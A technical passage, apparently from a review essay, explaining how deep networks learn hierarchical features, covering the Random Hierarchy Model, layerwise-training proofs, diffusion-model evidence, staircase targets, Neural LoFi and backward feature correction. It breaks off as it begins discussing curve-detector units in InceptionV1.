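P is the number of training examples, n_c is the number of classes, N(μ, α) is the number of examples of class α that begin with μ, and N(μ) is the number of examples of any class that do. On all 256 strings, the responses to "ab" and "ca" both change by (a_truck − a_cat)/32, those to "bb" and "ac" stay the same, and those to "cc" and "ba" change by the opposite amount. Synonyms now give the next layer identical inputs, so a layer can group its inputs usefully while the weights above it are still random.

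### Why the number of examples grows as m^L

With a small training set, the counts are too noisy to reveal the groups. Suppose that m, v and n_c are all 4, with s = 2 and L = 3. The pair at a given position depends on one choice at each level, so m^L = 64 equally likely routes lead from a label to a pair. There are mv = 16 possible pairs, so each has about 4 routes on average. Because the rules are random, the number of routes per pair typically varies by about √4 = 2, or 50%. This variation provides the signal by making some pairs more common in one class than in another.

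The training examples are spread over n_c·m·v = 64 combinations of class and pair. With P examples, each combination appears about P/64 times, and the relative sampling error is about 1/√(P/64). This equals the 50% signal when P = 256. In general,

signal ≈ (m^L / mv)^(−1/2) and noise ≈ (P / n_c mv)^(−1/2)

and the two are equal when P = n_c·m^L. The vocabulary size cancels out. This derivation treats the routes as independent, but Cagnetta and colleagues obtain the same result from a fuller calculation for large m and n_c.

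For a fixed number of classes, the number of training examples needed grows only as a power of the input length d. With m = 4 and s = 2, m^L equals d², so doubling the input length quadruples the number of examples.

The lowest level is the hardest to learn. Each level up has m times fewer routes from the label, so its signal is stronger. In the example with cats and trucks, a first hidden symbol of D, E or F makes the probability of a cat 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. One level up, a first symbol of P, Q or R makes it 1/2, 0 or 1. A network with enough data to group the lowest symbols therefore has more than enough to learn the levels above.

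### What the experiments found

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and filters that covered exactly s symbols. As the training set grew, the test error stayed high and then fell steeply. They defined the number of examples needed as the size of the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of the error from guessing. This number closely followed n_c·m^L as they varied m, L and n_c, and it didn't depend on the vocabulary size. Deep fully connected networks, whose design doesn't match the hierarchy, needed about s^L times as many examples, a number that still grows as a power of the input length.

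To test whether the networks group synonyms, the researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. They divided the mean squared change by the mean squared difference between the layer's activations for two unrelated inputs. A ratio near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the activations about as much as switching to an unrelated input, and 0 means that the swap doesn't change them.

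This sensitivity dropped at the same training set size as the test error. In networks trained with L = 3 and m = v = n_c = 8, the layers from the second onwards became insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms, the layers from the third onwards to swaps one level up, and so on. The first layer isn't enough because a single weighted sum generally can't give all synonyms the same response. For these settings, the formula gives 4,096 examples, out of about 16.8 million possible inputs.

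The swaps test hierarchy more directly than pictures of what excites a unit, because the experimenters know which parts exist and can replace them. All levels became insensitive to the swaps at the same training set size, as we would expect if the lowest level is the bottleneck. But this result is about the amount of training data, so it doesn't show that all layers learn at the same time within one training run.

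As a control, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every group of s symbols equally common in every class, at every level. The architecture still matched the hierarchy in the data, but the network's test error stayed close to that of random guessing even when it trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly for vocabularies larger than two. A hierarchy is therefore not enough for efficient learning, because small parts of the input also have to be correlated with the label.

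Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, had already made this point with a simpler task. The input was 128 bits, each 1 or −1, and the label was the product of five of them. When both values were equally likely, no single bit was correlated with the label, and a two-layer network failed completely. When each bit was 1 with probability 0.6, each of the five relevant bits had a correlation of about 0.0016 with the label, and the same network learned the task perfectly. Even a very weak correlation may therefore be enough if there are enough examples.

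### A proof for networks trained one layer at a time

Layerwise training, which trains one layer while the others stay fixed, can work well on this kind of data. Cagnetta and colleagues alternated single gradient steps with an algorithm that clustered similar representations, and this needed only about √n_c·m^L examples, fewer than joint training of all layers. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, then proved that a layerwise method without a separate clustering step succeeds. Their network is convolutional and has L layers, each trained as follows:

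1. Divide the input into patches of s symbols, and pass each patch through a fixed nonlinear map made of cosines and sines of random projections.
2. Train a matrix W by gradient descent to predict the label from the first patch alone, using squared error and weight decay. All later layers are ignored at this stage, and the problem has a single minimum.
3. Apply W to every patch and rescale each result so that its entries add up to 1. These results are the symbols of a new input, s times shorter, for the next layer.

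Using only the first patch is enough because the same rules apply at every position, and by the last layer the first patch covers the whole input.

The best prediction of the label from one patch is the list of class probabilities given that patch. With the rules above, the first layer should therefore map both "ab" and "ca" to (1/3, 2/3), "bb" and "ac" to (1/2, 1/2), and "cc" and "ba" to (2/3, 1/3). These vectors can stand in for the symbols D, E and F, which the network never recovers.

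The random map in the next layer has to treat nearly equal vectors as the same symbol and clearly different ones as different symbols. It approximates the similarity function exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets the scale. With σ = 0.05, two estimates for D that are 0.01 apart have a similarity of 0.98, while the vectors for D and E, which are 0.24 apart, have a similarity below 0.0001.

Ren and colleagues prove that this procedure learns the task with O(m^((1+o(1))L)) examples, where o(1) shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The network's width and the number of training steps are polynomial in m^L and the model's other parameters. Patches l levels below the label that aren't synonyms differ in their class probabilities by about m^(−l/2), so telling them apart takes a number of examples proportional to m^l. For m = 4 and L = 3, the layers need examples in the ratio 64:16:4 from lowest to highest,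 so the lowest layer accounts for most of the total. Errors don't compound rapidly across layers, because the accuracy required of one layer depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the next.

The theorem assumes that no possible patch is too rare and that patches with different meanings have sufficiently different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues verify these assumptions for random rules when m, v and s grow in proportion to log d and the first symbol at each level is uniformly distributed.

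The result describes how the number of training examples needed grows, but it doesn't give useful numbers for small problems. The proof's bound includes a factor of v²m²sL, which is 1,536 for m = v = 4, s = 2 and L = 3. Multiplying this by m^L = 64 gives 98,304 examples before constants and logarithms, which is more than the 65,536 different inputs possible with four classes.

Ren and colleagues also propose three general conditions under which training one layer at a time should work:

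- **Correlation with the label.** The lower-level parts must be correlated with the final output, so that the first layer can learn something while the layers above are untrained.
- **Clean signal.** A lower layer that fits the label mustn't overfit structure that belongs to higher levels. In the Random Hierarchy Model, once we know that the hidden symbol is D, whether it appears as "ab" or "ca" gives no further information about the label.
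- **Weak identifiability.** Fitting the label must also produce features that the next layer can reuse. If D and E happened to have the same class probabilities, the first layer would merge them and no later layer could separate them.

Together these conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. When the signal isn't clean, later layers may have to help correct earlier ones (backward feature correction), which layerwise training doesn't allow.

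In this proof, the weights each layer applies to its input are random and fixed, and training only changes how the results are combined. Each layer is close to a kernel method, and hierarchical features arise from stacking the layers. The theorem therefore explains how a network can build useful symbols out of simpler ones, but not how a filter that starts as noise becomes an edge detector. Designing the network also requires knowing s in advance, and Ren and colleagues leave open what happens when the shape of the hierarchy is unknown.

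### What is still a conjecture about shallow networks

The theorem proves only the deep-network half of the comparison. For shallow networks, Ren and colleagues give a conjectured requirement of m^(s^L). With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, this is 65,536, compared with m^L = 64 for deep networks. Both numbers are scaling estimates, not exact counts. With four classes, for example, the deep estimate becomes 256.

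The evidence for the claim about shallow networks comes from two-layer fully connected networks, which learned the task only when trained on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. In these experiments, L and s were both 2, so every input had four symbols, and the researchers made the task larger by increasing the vocabulary. Because the input length was fixed, the claim that the amount of data required grows exponentially with length is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

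The formula m^(s^L) is also too large when s is greater than 2. For s = 3 and L = 2, it gives m⁹, but each class has only m⁴ different inputs. Shallow networks seem instead to need a fixed fraction of all inputs, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with d.

There are proofs for related problems. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz showed that layerwise training of a deep network can learn certain tree-shaped circuits of AND and OR gates that a two-layer network with bounded weights needs exponentially many units to represent. *Deep Learning and Hierarchal Generative Models* (2016) studies data generated from a tree, much like the Random Hierarchy Model. It proves a separation between deep and shallow algorithms, but it defines a shallow algorithm as one that receives only a summary of the labelled data, such as how often each feature value occurs with each label. A two-layer network trained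 by gradient descent isn't restricted in this way.

### Supplying the intermediate labels

Learning is easier if the training data also include labels for the parts. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) considers examples that come with all the labels that apply to them, simple and complex. A photograph of a car might also have labels for wheels, windows, curves and dark areas. The simplest labels must be easy to compute from the input, and every other label must be easy to compute from simpler ones. Here, "easy" means that the sign of a low-degree polynomial gives the answer. The algorithm isn't told which labels are simple.

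Daniely proves that a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, learns all the labels from a polynomial number of examples when trained one layer at a time. The first trained layer predicts the simplest labels correctly. Further layers make those predictions more confident, until the next labels become easy functions of the predictions. Each level of the hierarchy therefore takes several layers.

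This result covers much deeper hierarchies than earlier results do, including functions that only a circuit of polynomial depth can compute. It also doesn't assume a specific input distribution, whereas Ren and colleagues' proof depends on how the Random Hierarchy Model generates its data. However, training must supply the intermediate answers, which Ren and colleagues' network has to learn from the class label alone.

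Daniely argues that people supply such answers unintentionally, because the internet contains labels of every degree of difficulty. Daniely formalizes this by modeling a teacher's brain as a circuit and each extra label as a majority vote among randomly chosen units in it. With enough of these labels, the hierarchy becomes learnable. This may be a reasonable model of training on web-scale data, but it doesn't fit the networks discussed here very well. As Daniely acknowledges, a training example usually comes with just one of its positive labels, so the theorem doesn't explain how a network trained only on the label "car" could learn to detect wheels.

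### Do photographs have this structure?

The most direct evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added a controlled amount of noise to ImageNet photographs and had a diffusion model remove it. A little noise changed only details. When the noising ran for about half its full time, the class of the image changed abruptly, yet smaller features often survived. In one case, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears.

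They measured this on 10,000 photographs by comparing a ConvNeXt's activations for the original and regenerated images. As the noise increased, the final outputs suddenly became much less similar, while similarity in the early layers declined smoothly. After the class had changed, the early layers were the most similar. The Random Hierarchy Model predicts this pattern, because in a deep hierarchy the chance of recovering the label collapses at a certain noise level, while the chance of recovering the lowest symbols declines gradually.

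A follow-up study by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, looked at which parts of an image change together. If a hidden symbol changes, everything below it should change as a block, and the blocks should be largest when the label is about to change. The researchers divided images into a 7 by 7 grid and estimated the typical block size from the correlations between changes in different squares. This size peaked at 60–70% of the full noising time, which is also where the class changed. In artificial Gaussian images with long-range correlations but no hierarchy, the distance over which changes are correlated kept growing until the image was pure noise, so similarity between neighbouring regions does not by itself explain the peak in photographs.

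I think this is fairly good evidence that photographs have some hierarchical structure, but both studies use trained networks to represent the images. The second represents each square with CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. Its representation of one square also depends on the rest of the image, and this alone could make squares appear to change together.

Cagnetta and colleagues also estimate from their formula how many examples CIFAR-10 should require. With ten classes, three levels (L) and between 5 and 15 synonyms per symbol (m), the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support, because nobody has measured m or L for photographs. With four levels instead of three, the same range of synonyms would give about 6,000 to 500,000.

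Several of the model's assumptions fail for photographs. Its symbols are discrete and have fixed positions, while an eye can move slightly without changing what the picture shows. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) relaxes the fixed positions by adding s₀ blank positions for every informative symbol and letting the symbol occupy any place among them. With s = 2, L = 3 and s₀ = 1, the input has 64 positions, and 8 of them contain information. A convolutional network then needs about (s₀ + 1)²·n_c·m^L examples, up to a constant, so the blanks multiply the number of examples by 4. Without shared weights, the factor is (s₀ + 1)^L, which is 8 here and grows with every level.

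The change also explains why, among common architectures trained on CIFAR-10, those whose outputs vary less when an image is slightly deformed tend to have lower test error. In Tomasini and Wyart's model, networks become insensitive to shifted symbols and to swapped synonyms at the same training set size, so the same correlation appears.

A more serious difficulty is that the Random Hierarchy Model relies on correlations between patches and labels to drive learning from the first layer up. In photographs, Chowers and Weiss found almost no correlation between small patches and ordinary class labels, and these labels seem to shape the first layer very little. Labels based on patch energy did change the energy profile, most of all when they depended on a component that the network trained on random labels had not learned.

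Networks could still learn from photographs by grouping synonyms. Chowers and Weiss measured linear correlations, whereas the counting argument treats every patch as a separate symbol, which can reveal relationships that a linear measure misses. The accuracy of BagNets also shows that small patches contain some information about the class. Perhaps patch statistics mostly determine the first layer and label-driven grouping begins above it, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

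Photographs also probably violate the clean-signal condition. In the Random Hierarchy Model, once we know a hidden symbol, how it appears is independent of the rest of the input. But in a photograph, even once we know that a part is an ear, the colour of its fur is still correlated with the colour of the fur on the rest of the animal. That colour may also help to identify the breed, so training a layer to predict the label from the ear alone could lead it to mix information about colour with information about which part it is.

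## How one layer's features make the next layer's learnable

Training one layer at a time works on the Random Hierarchy Model because small parts of the input are correlated with the label. Without such correlations, a network has to find several relevant inputs at once, which can take far longer.

### Staircases and leaps

Suppose that an input has d coordinates, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that the label y depends on only three of them. Here are two possible targets:

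x₁x₂x₃  and  x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both have degree 3 and use the same coordinates, but gradient descent learns the second much faster. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, explain why by looking at the gradient at the start of training. Take a hidden unit with the response σ(w·x), where σ is a smooth nonlinearity and every weight starts at 1/√d or −1/√d. The gradient for the weight w₁ is proportional to the average of

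y · x₁ · σ′(w·x)

For the first target, y·x₁ equals x₂x₃, because x₁² is always 1. Only the part of σ′(w·x) that also contains x₂x₃ contributes to the average, and its size is about w₂w₃. With d = 100, this is only 0.01, and the gradients for w₂ and w₃ are just as weak.

For the second target, y·x₁ contains the constant 1, so w₁ gets a strong gradient immediately. Once w₁ is large, the term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁. The term x₁x₂x₃ then gives w₃ a gradient proportional to w₁w₂. Each coordinate makes the next one easier to find, and researchers call such a target a staircase.

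The leap of a target is the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds, when we list the terms in the order that makes this number as small as possible. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms add one, two and four coordinates, so the leap is 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. Each step uses a new example, so this is also the number of examples. A fixed kernel needs at least about d^degree examples, whatever the leap. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms:

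| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10¹² | 10,000 |

Adding a single intermediate term makes the six-coordinate product about a million times cheaper to learn.

The leap may also explain why Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's two-layer network learned a product of five bits out of 128 only when the bits were biased. With unbiased bits, the product has a leap of 5, so learning it would take an estimated 128⁴, or about 270 million, steps. A biased bit is its mean plus a fluctuation, so the product expands into terms of every degree. These terms form a staircase that starts with very weak single-bit terms.

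The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for certain targets, with Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer. In the proof, the hidden layer trains before the output weights, and an extra step keeps the hidden layer's weights from growing too large. In a simulation without these restrictions, a network with 300 hidden units learned a target with four terms, and its loss went through a series of plateaus and sudden drops.

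Since one hidden layer is enough to learn a staircase, the theory doesn't yet explain why a network would need several layers.

### Keeping what separates the classes

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, replace gradient descent with a simpler procedure, Neural LoFi, in which the features of one layer determine what the next layer can find. Let the label y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with equally many examples of each, and let z be the input to the current layer. For the first layer, z is the image itself. Each layer then goes through these steps:

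1. Average y·z over the n training examples. This gives the direction along which the means of the two classes differ.
2. Form the label-weighted matrix C = (1/n) Σ y z zᵀ.
3. Keep the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, together with the direction from step 1. Project z onto these directions and discard the rest.
4. Multiply the projections by a random matrix and apply a nonlinearity. The result is the next layer's z.

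After the last layer, the procedure fits an ordinary linear classifier.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀCv is the average of y(v·z)². This is half the difference between the two classes in their mean squared response along v. In the earlier example, two neighbouring pixels had variance 1 and covariance 0.9. Suppose that this is true of animals, while for vehicles the covariance is only 0.5. If both classes have zero mean, C is half the difference between the two covariance matrices:

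```
C =   0    0.2
      0.2  0
```

The eigenvalues of C are 0.2 for the brightness direction (1, 1)/√2 and −0.2 for the edge direction (1, −1)/√2. C gives the two directions equal weight because the classes differ equally along both. Principal component analysis would rank brightness far above the edge, since their variances over both classes together are 1.7 and 0.3.

Chowers and Weiss found almost no correlation between class labels and the components of small patches. Their measurement corresponds to step 1, so it doesn't rule out a signal in C, which depends on squared responses.

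Depth helps because the random expansion in step 4 produces nonlinear combinations of the features that the layer kept, so a pattern that was too complicated for one layer's C may be simple enough for the next layer's. Dandi and colleagues call this low-degree compositionality. A hierarchy helps only if each level is detectable in simple statistics of the level below.

However, discarding directions can remove inputs that later layers need. If we apply the procedure to the raw inputs of the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, step 1 finds x₁, and the eigenvectors of C involve x₁ and x₂. But the average of y·x₃·x_j is zero for every j, so the first layer discards x₃ and no later layer can recover it. Gradient descent avoids this problem because the same layer keeps learning after it has found x₁ and x₂. The researchers suggest a version with repeated passes as future work.

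### How the procedure follows from gradient descent

Neural LoFi comes from a special case of gradient descent in which the layers train one at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer starts with much smaller weights than the layer below it, and the output weights are the smallest. The network's output therefore stays close to zero while a layer trains, so the error on each example is approximately the label y.

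Consider a unit with weights w in the layer that is training, and let a be the rate at which the network's output changes with the unit's activation. A gradient step adds η·a times the average of y·σ′(w·z)·z to the weights. Because the weights are small, w·z is close to zero, and σ′(w·z) is approximately c₀ + c₁(w·z). Substituting this gives

w(t+1) ≈ w(t) + ηa · [c₀ · average(y z) + c₁ C w(t)]

The first term in the brackets moves the unit along the direction from step 1. The second multiplies the part of w along each eigenvector of C by 1 + ηac₁λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the parts with the largest eigenvalues change fastest. The number a is random and can have either sign, so some units amplify directions with positive eigenvalues and others amplify directions with negative ones. This is why the procedure ranks eigenvalues by absolute value. Each unit also starts with different random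 weights, so it ends up with a different mixture of the amplified directions, which the random matrix in step 4 imitates.

The theorem behind this approximation covers only a short period at the start of each layer's training, when the weights stay about as small as they began and the term with C changes them by a vanishing fraction. Dandi and colleagues hypothesize that further training selects the leading eigenvectors. The theorem also requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU. With tanh, c₁ is zero and the term with C disappears.

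### When a feature rises above the noise

With a limited number of examples, C contains random noise, and its leading eigenvectors may be noise too. Let ρ be the absolute eigenvalue that a feature would have with unlimited data. The feature should become detectable at about

n ≈ r²D/ρ²

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here r is the variance at which noise does the most damage, and D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions not yet selected whose variance is above r. If those directions have variances λ_j, then D = Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + r).

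Suppose 200 directions remain, each with variance 1. Then r = 1 and D = 100. A feature with ρ = 0.1 should appear at around 10,000 examples, and a feature half as strong at around 40,000. Features therefore emerge one after another as the training set grows.

To test this, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles. They treated the eigenvectors of C computed from all 60,000 images as the true ones and measured how closely the eigenvectors from smaller random subsets matched them. The match improved sharply near the predicted subset sizes.

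The test's design guarantees some of the agreement. At 60,000 images the subset is the whole dataset, so the match must be perfect whatever the theory predicts. In the convolutional version, the researchers also sorted both the measured curves and the predicted sizes before pairing them, so the two had to come in the same order. The experiment does support the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is all the researchers claim for it.

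### Targets that need more than one step

The benefit of depth is clearest for an artificial target with two hidden levels. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers. The first level has √d features (ten when d = 100), each a quadratic function of the inputs. The second level is a single quadratic function of those features, and the label is the hyperbolic tangent of that function's value.

As a function of the inputs, this target has degree at least 4, because its lower-degree parts vanish as d grows. A fixed kernel therefore needs at least about d⁴ = 100,000,000 examples to do better than a constant guess.

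Neural LoFi starts from a random nonlinear expansion of the inputs and at first has to find only the ten quadratic features. There are roughly d² = 10,000 possible quadratic terms, so D is about 10,000. The correlation ρ is about 1/√10 and r is about 1, so the formula gives 10,000/0.1 = 100,000 examples, or d^2.5. The next step is a quadratic problem in ten variables instead of a hundred, so it adds few examples to the total.

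In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped at about this scale, and the learned features began to match the hidden ones at the same point. The theorem requires the number of hidden features to grow more slowly than √d, so these simulations fall just outside its conditions.

Methods based on the AGOP should be slower on this target because they must fit a predictor before taking its gradients. With far fewer than 100,000,000 examples, the kernel's prediction is almost constant, so its gradients should contain little information about the hidden features. Dandi and colleagues proved that the prediction fails. They expect the AGOP to fail too but haven't proved it. Zhu and colleagues' proof that the AGOP can find relevant directions early doesn't apply here, because it relies on low-degree terms that involve those directions.

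The researchers proved the whole argument for a simpler target, a quadratic function of a few unknown directions. With far fewer than d² examples, almost none of the AGOP lies along the relevant directions, while Neural LoFi needs only somewhat more than d·log d examples to find them. For d = 100, d·log d is about 460 and d² is 10,000. But much of this advantage comes from discarding noise. The two methods start from nearly the same estimated matrix, and Neural LoFi keeps only its leading eigenvectors, while the AGOP in this comparison keeps all of them. Truncating the AGOP the same way might remove much of the advantage.

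Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, had already found a similar benefit in networks trained by gradient descent. One of their target functions reduces d Gaussian inputs to √d weighted sums, applies a polynomial of degree 3 to each, adds the results with random weights, and takes the hyperbolic tangent of the sum. With d = 100, the number of relevant variables shrinks from 100 to 10 to 1.

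A three-layer network trained one layer at a time goes through the same steps. Its first layer finds the ten weighted sums from about d^1.5 = 1,000 examples, and its second layer needs about as many to find the single quantity that determines the label. The number of examples needed to learn the final function doesn't grow with d. A fixed kernel needs about d² = 10,000 examples just to learn the quadratic part of the target. A two-layer network can find the ten sums, but then has to fit a complicated function of ten variables in one step.

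The proof covers only layerwise training. In simulations, networks that trained all three layers jointly seemed to reduce the dimension in the same way.

### Edge-like filters without backpropagation

The inputs in these solvable models are pure noise, so the features come entirely from the target, but photographs have statistical structure of their own. Dandi and colleagues ran Neural LoFi on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, using a convolutional version that averages C over all positions in the image. The procedure found its filters without backpropagation. At the pixel level, the leading direction responded to colour and the next ones to local contrast and edges.

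This is weak evidence that the labels produce edge filters, for much the same reason as with ConvRFM, the kernel method that learns edge detectors from the AGOP. The covariance matrix of each class has wave-like eigenvectors, and so does the difference between two such matrices. C should therefore have edge-like eigenvectors in small patches for almost any labels, although the labels determine which of them the layer keeps.

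The researchers also compared the responses of the sixth-ranked feature at successive depths. Near the input, it responded to edges and contrast in general. Deeper features responded only to more structured patterns. This fits the weakest sense of hierarchy, in which preferred patterns grow more complex with depth, but the evidence is a visual impression from a few images.

Neural LoFi classified test images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, or better, when training images were few or gradient descent had run only briefly. With more images and longer training, gradient descent did better, as we would expect if Neural LoFi captures only the early part of feature learning.

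To compare the features themselves, the researchers trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers. They took the eight strongest input directions of each layer's weight matrix and measured how much of the resulting features lay within the space of Neural LoFi's features for that layer. When the layers trained one at a time, the overlap rose in the layer being trained and stayed roughly constant in finished layers. This clean layer-by-layer pattern disappeared when the layers trained jointly.

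The researchers take this as support for Neural LoFi as a layerwise approximation. But practical networks usually train all their layers together. The missing transitions have at least two explanations: the layers might go through the same process at overlapping times, or the later layers might change what the earlier ones learn.

### Layers that learn at the same time

*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) analyses a case in which all the layers train at once and depend on one another. The target function resembles a convolutional network whose patches don't overlap. The first level applies one filter with d weights to every patch of d inputs, then applies a nonlinearity to each result. The next level does the same to groups of d results, and after K levels a single number remains. With d = 100 and K = 3, the target has a million inputs but only 300 unknown weights.

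Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ measure how well the network's three filters match those of the target, where 1 is a perfect match. Random filters start with a match of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 here. Early in training, each match grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the others:

dm₁/dt ∝ m₂m₃

At the start, this product is 0.01. It rises to 0.25 once the other two filters reach 0.5, so the first filter then improves 25 times as fast. The two-weight linear network behaves similarly, since each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. In this model, learning in the later layers speeds up learning in the earlier ones as much as the reverse.

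Bruna proved that stochastic gradient descent can recover all the filters from about d^(K−1) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 10,000 in this case. Under further assumptions, a shallow network can't approximate the target efficiently, because the number of units it needs grows as a power of d, and the exponent increases as the allowed error shrinks.

The recovery proof requires a favourable random start, whose probability doesn't shrink as d grows. It also requires an unusual objective, the correlation between the network's output and the target. Squared error would add a gradient term that depends on the size of the network's output. With three levels and d = 100, this term is about 1/√d = 0.1 at the start, while the useful signal is about 1/d = 0.01. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover squared error when there are more than two levels.

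In *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (a companion paper with the same main title), Dai and Bruna (2026) prove that, for two levels, both filters reach a substantial match after about d(log d)² examples. The nonlinearity must have a nonzero average slope. Otherwise, each match also grows at a rate proportional to a power of its own size, which is tiny at the start, and in simulations the network failed to learn.

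Both papers also assume that each of the target's filters spreads its weight over many inputs, so that no single patch dominates. The inputs are again Gaussian noise, so the model describes how a network finds a filter the target contains, but not why that filter would detect edges.

### Later layers that repair earlier ones

Later layers can also affect earlier ones by removing a misleading signal. Suppose the target is x + 0.1x³, where x is a standard Gaussian. A linear function trained alone settles at 1.3x, because x³ is correlated with x. If a cubic term trains alongside it, that term fits the 0.1x³ part of the target, and the linear coefficient falls to 1.

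Backward feature correction is the same effect between layers. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate it with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the higher layer would reuse this inside the square. But a lower layer that trains alone also fits as much of the last term as it can. It might learn (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, and any higher layer would then have to build on a feature that includes unwanted x₃ terms. When both layers train together, the higher layer gradually fits the last term, which removes it from the remaining error, and the lower layer loses its dependence on x₃.

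Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens in a class of deep networks. If α_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ's contribution to the target, then after the layers up to ℓ have trained, the squared error in the features of a lower layer j is at most about

(α_{ℓ+1}² + ε²)/α_j²

where ε is the network's remaining prediction error. Suppose three successive layers contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Training the lowest of them alone leaves a squared error of about 0.01 in its features, and adding the next one reduces this to about 0.0001. So the lower layer has to get most of the way by itself, and the layers above make a small correction.

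The assumptions are far from ordinary practice. Every unit squares its input, skip connections link layers that aren't adjacent, and the first layer's features are fixed in advance. Each layer must contribute much less than the one below it, and depth must grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is only about 2.6. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that kernel methods need a number of examples that grows faster than any power of d to learn these targets. They argue that layerwise training fails too, but they don't prove it.

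The assumption about shrinking contributions has some support in real networks. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of the images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Allen-Zhu and Li also compared layerwise and joint training in VGG-19 and a wide 34-layer ResNet. Layerwise training was less accurate from the second hidden layer on. In networks of moderate width, its accuracy stopped improving after about three layers.

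These experiments show that joint training matters, but not that overfitting in the lower layers is the reason. In the AlexNet experiment, the first layer initially trained alone beneath frozen, untrained layers, so its gradients passed through random weights. Its later improvement under joint training may reflect better gradients, as in Bruna's model. In layerwise training, a layer also learns only features that immediately help predict the label. It can miss a feature that becomes useful only in combination with others, as the first Neural LoFi layer missed x₃ in the staircase.

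Joint training isn't always better. Cagnetta and colleagues' layerwise method needed fewer examples than joint training on the Random Hierarchy Model, where a lower layer has nothing misleading to fit.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A network could build later features from earlier ones while also correcting the earlier ones as the later layers train. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory includes both processes, while Dandi and colleagues note that their framework lacks backward correction. Measuring how much each process contributes in a real network requires experiments where the two would produce different results.

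The simplest test of whether later layers correct a lower layer is to freeze the lower layer once it has finished learning by itself. This should reduce accuracy if later layers correct it, but not if features only build forward. Freezing improved accuracy in *SVCCA*, but that may not count against correction, because the lower layers had first trained jointly with the rest and may already have been corrected. It would be more informative to freeze the first layer at many different times, in both joint and layerwise training, and compare the final accuracies.

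Artificial data allow a more specific test. We could modify the Random Hierarchy Model so that the choice among synonyms depends slightly on symbols elsewhere in the input, as fur colour does in photographs. Backward correction implies that joint training should gain an advantage as this dependence grows. The first layer's features should also lose sensitivity to the choice of synonym as the later layers learn to use that information themselves.

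Neither test separates correction from the stronger gradients of Bruna's model, since both effects make joint training better. Residual networks make it possible to separate them, because their skip connections carry each layer's output forward directly. We can block the gradients that flow back through the later layers' weights and keep those that flow through the skip connections. The later layers still reduce the error, so they can still remove a misleading signal, but gradients through their weights no longer train the earlier layers to supply particular features.

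Allen-Zhu and Li cite experiments in which residual networks trained this way performed about as well as usual on standard datasets. This favours correction over better gradients as the explanation, at least in residual networks. AlexNet and VGG have no skip connections, so every gradient that reaches their first layer passes through the later layers' weights. Blocking those gradients would stop the first layer from learning.

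## What taking a trained network apart can and cannot establish

The theories of layerwise and joint training predict which features should result from a given rule for changing weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start with a trained network and try to establish what its parts compute. One of their most detailed studies of a vision network covers just ten units and shows how strong this kind of evidence can be.

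### Ten units that detect curves

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. The units are in an early layer, 3b, and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation. ImageNet has labels for objects but none for curves, so the claim that these units detect curves needs support.

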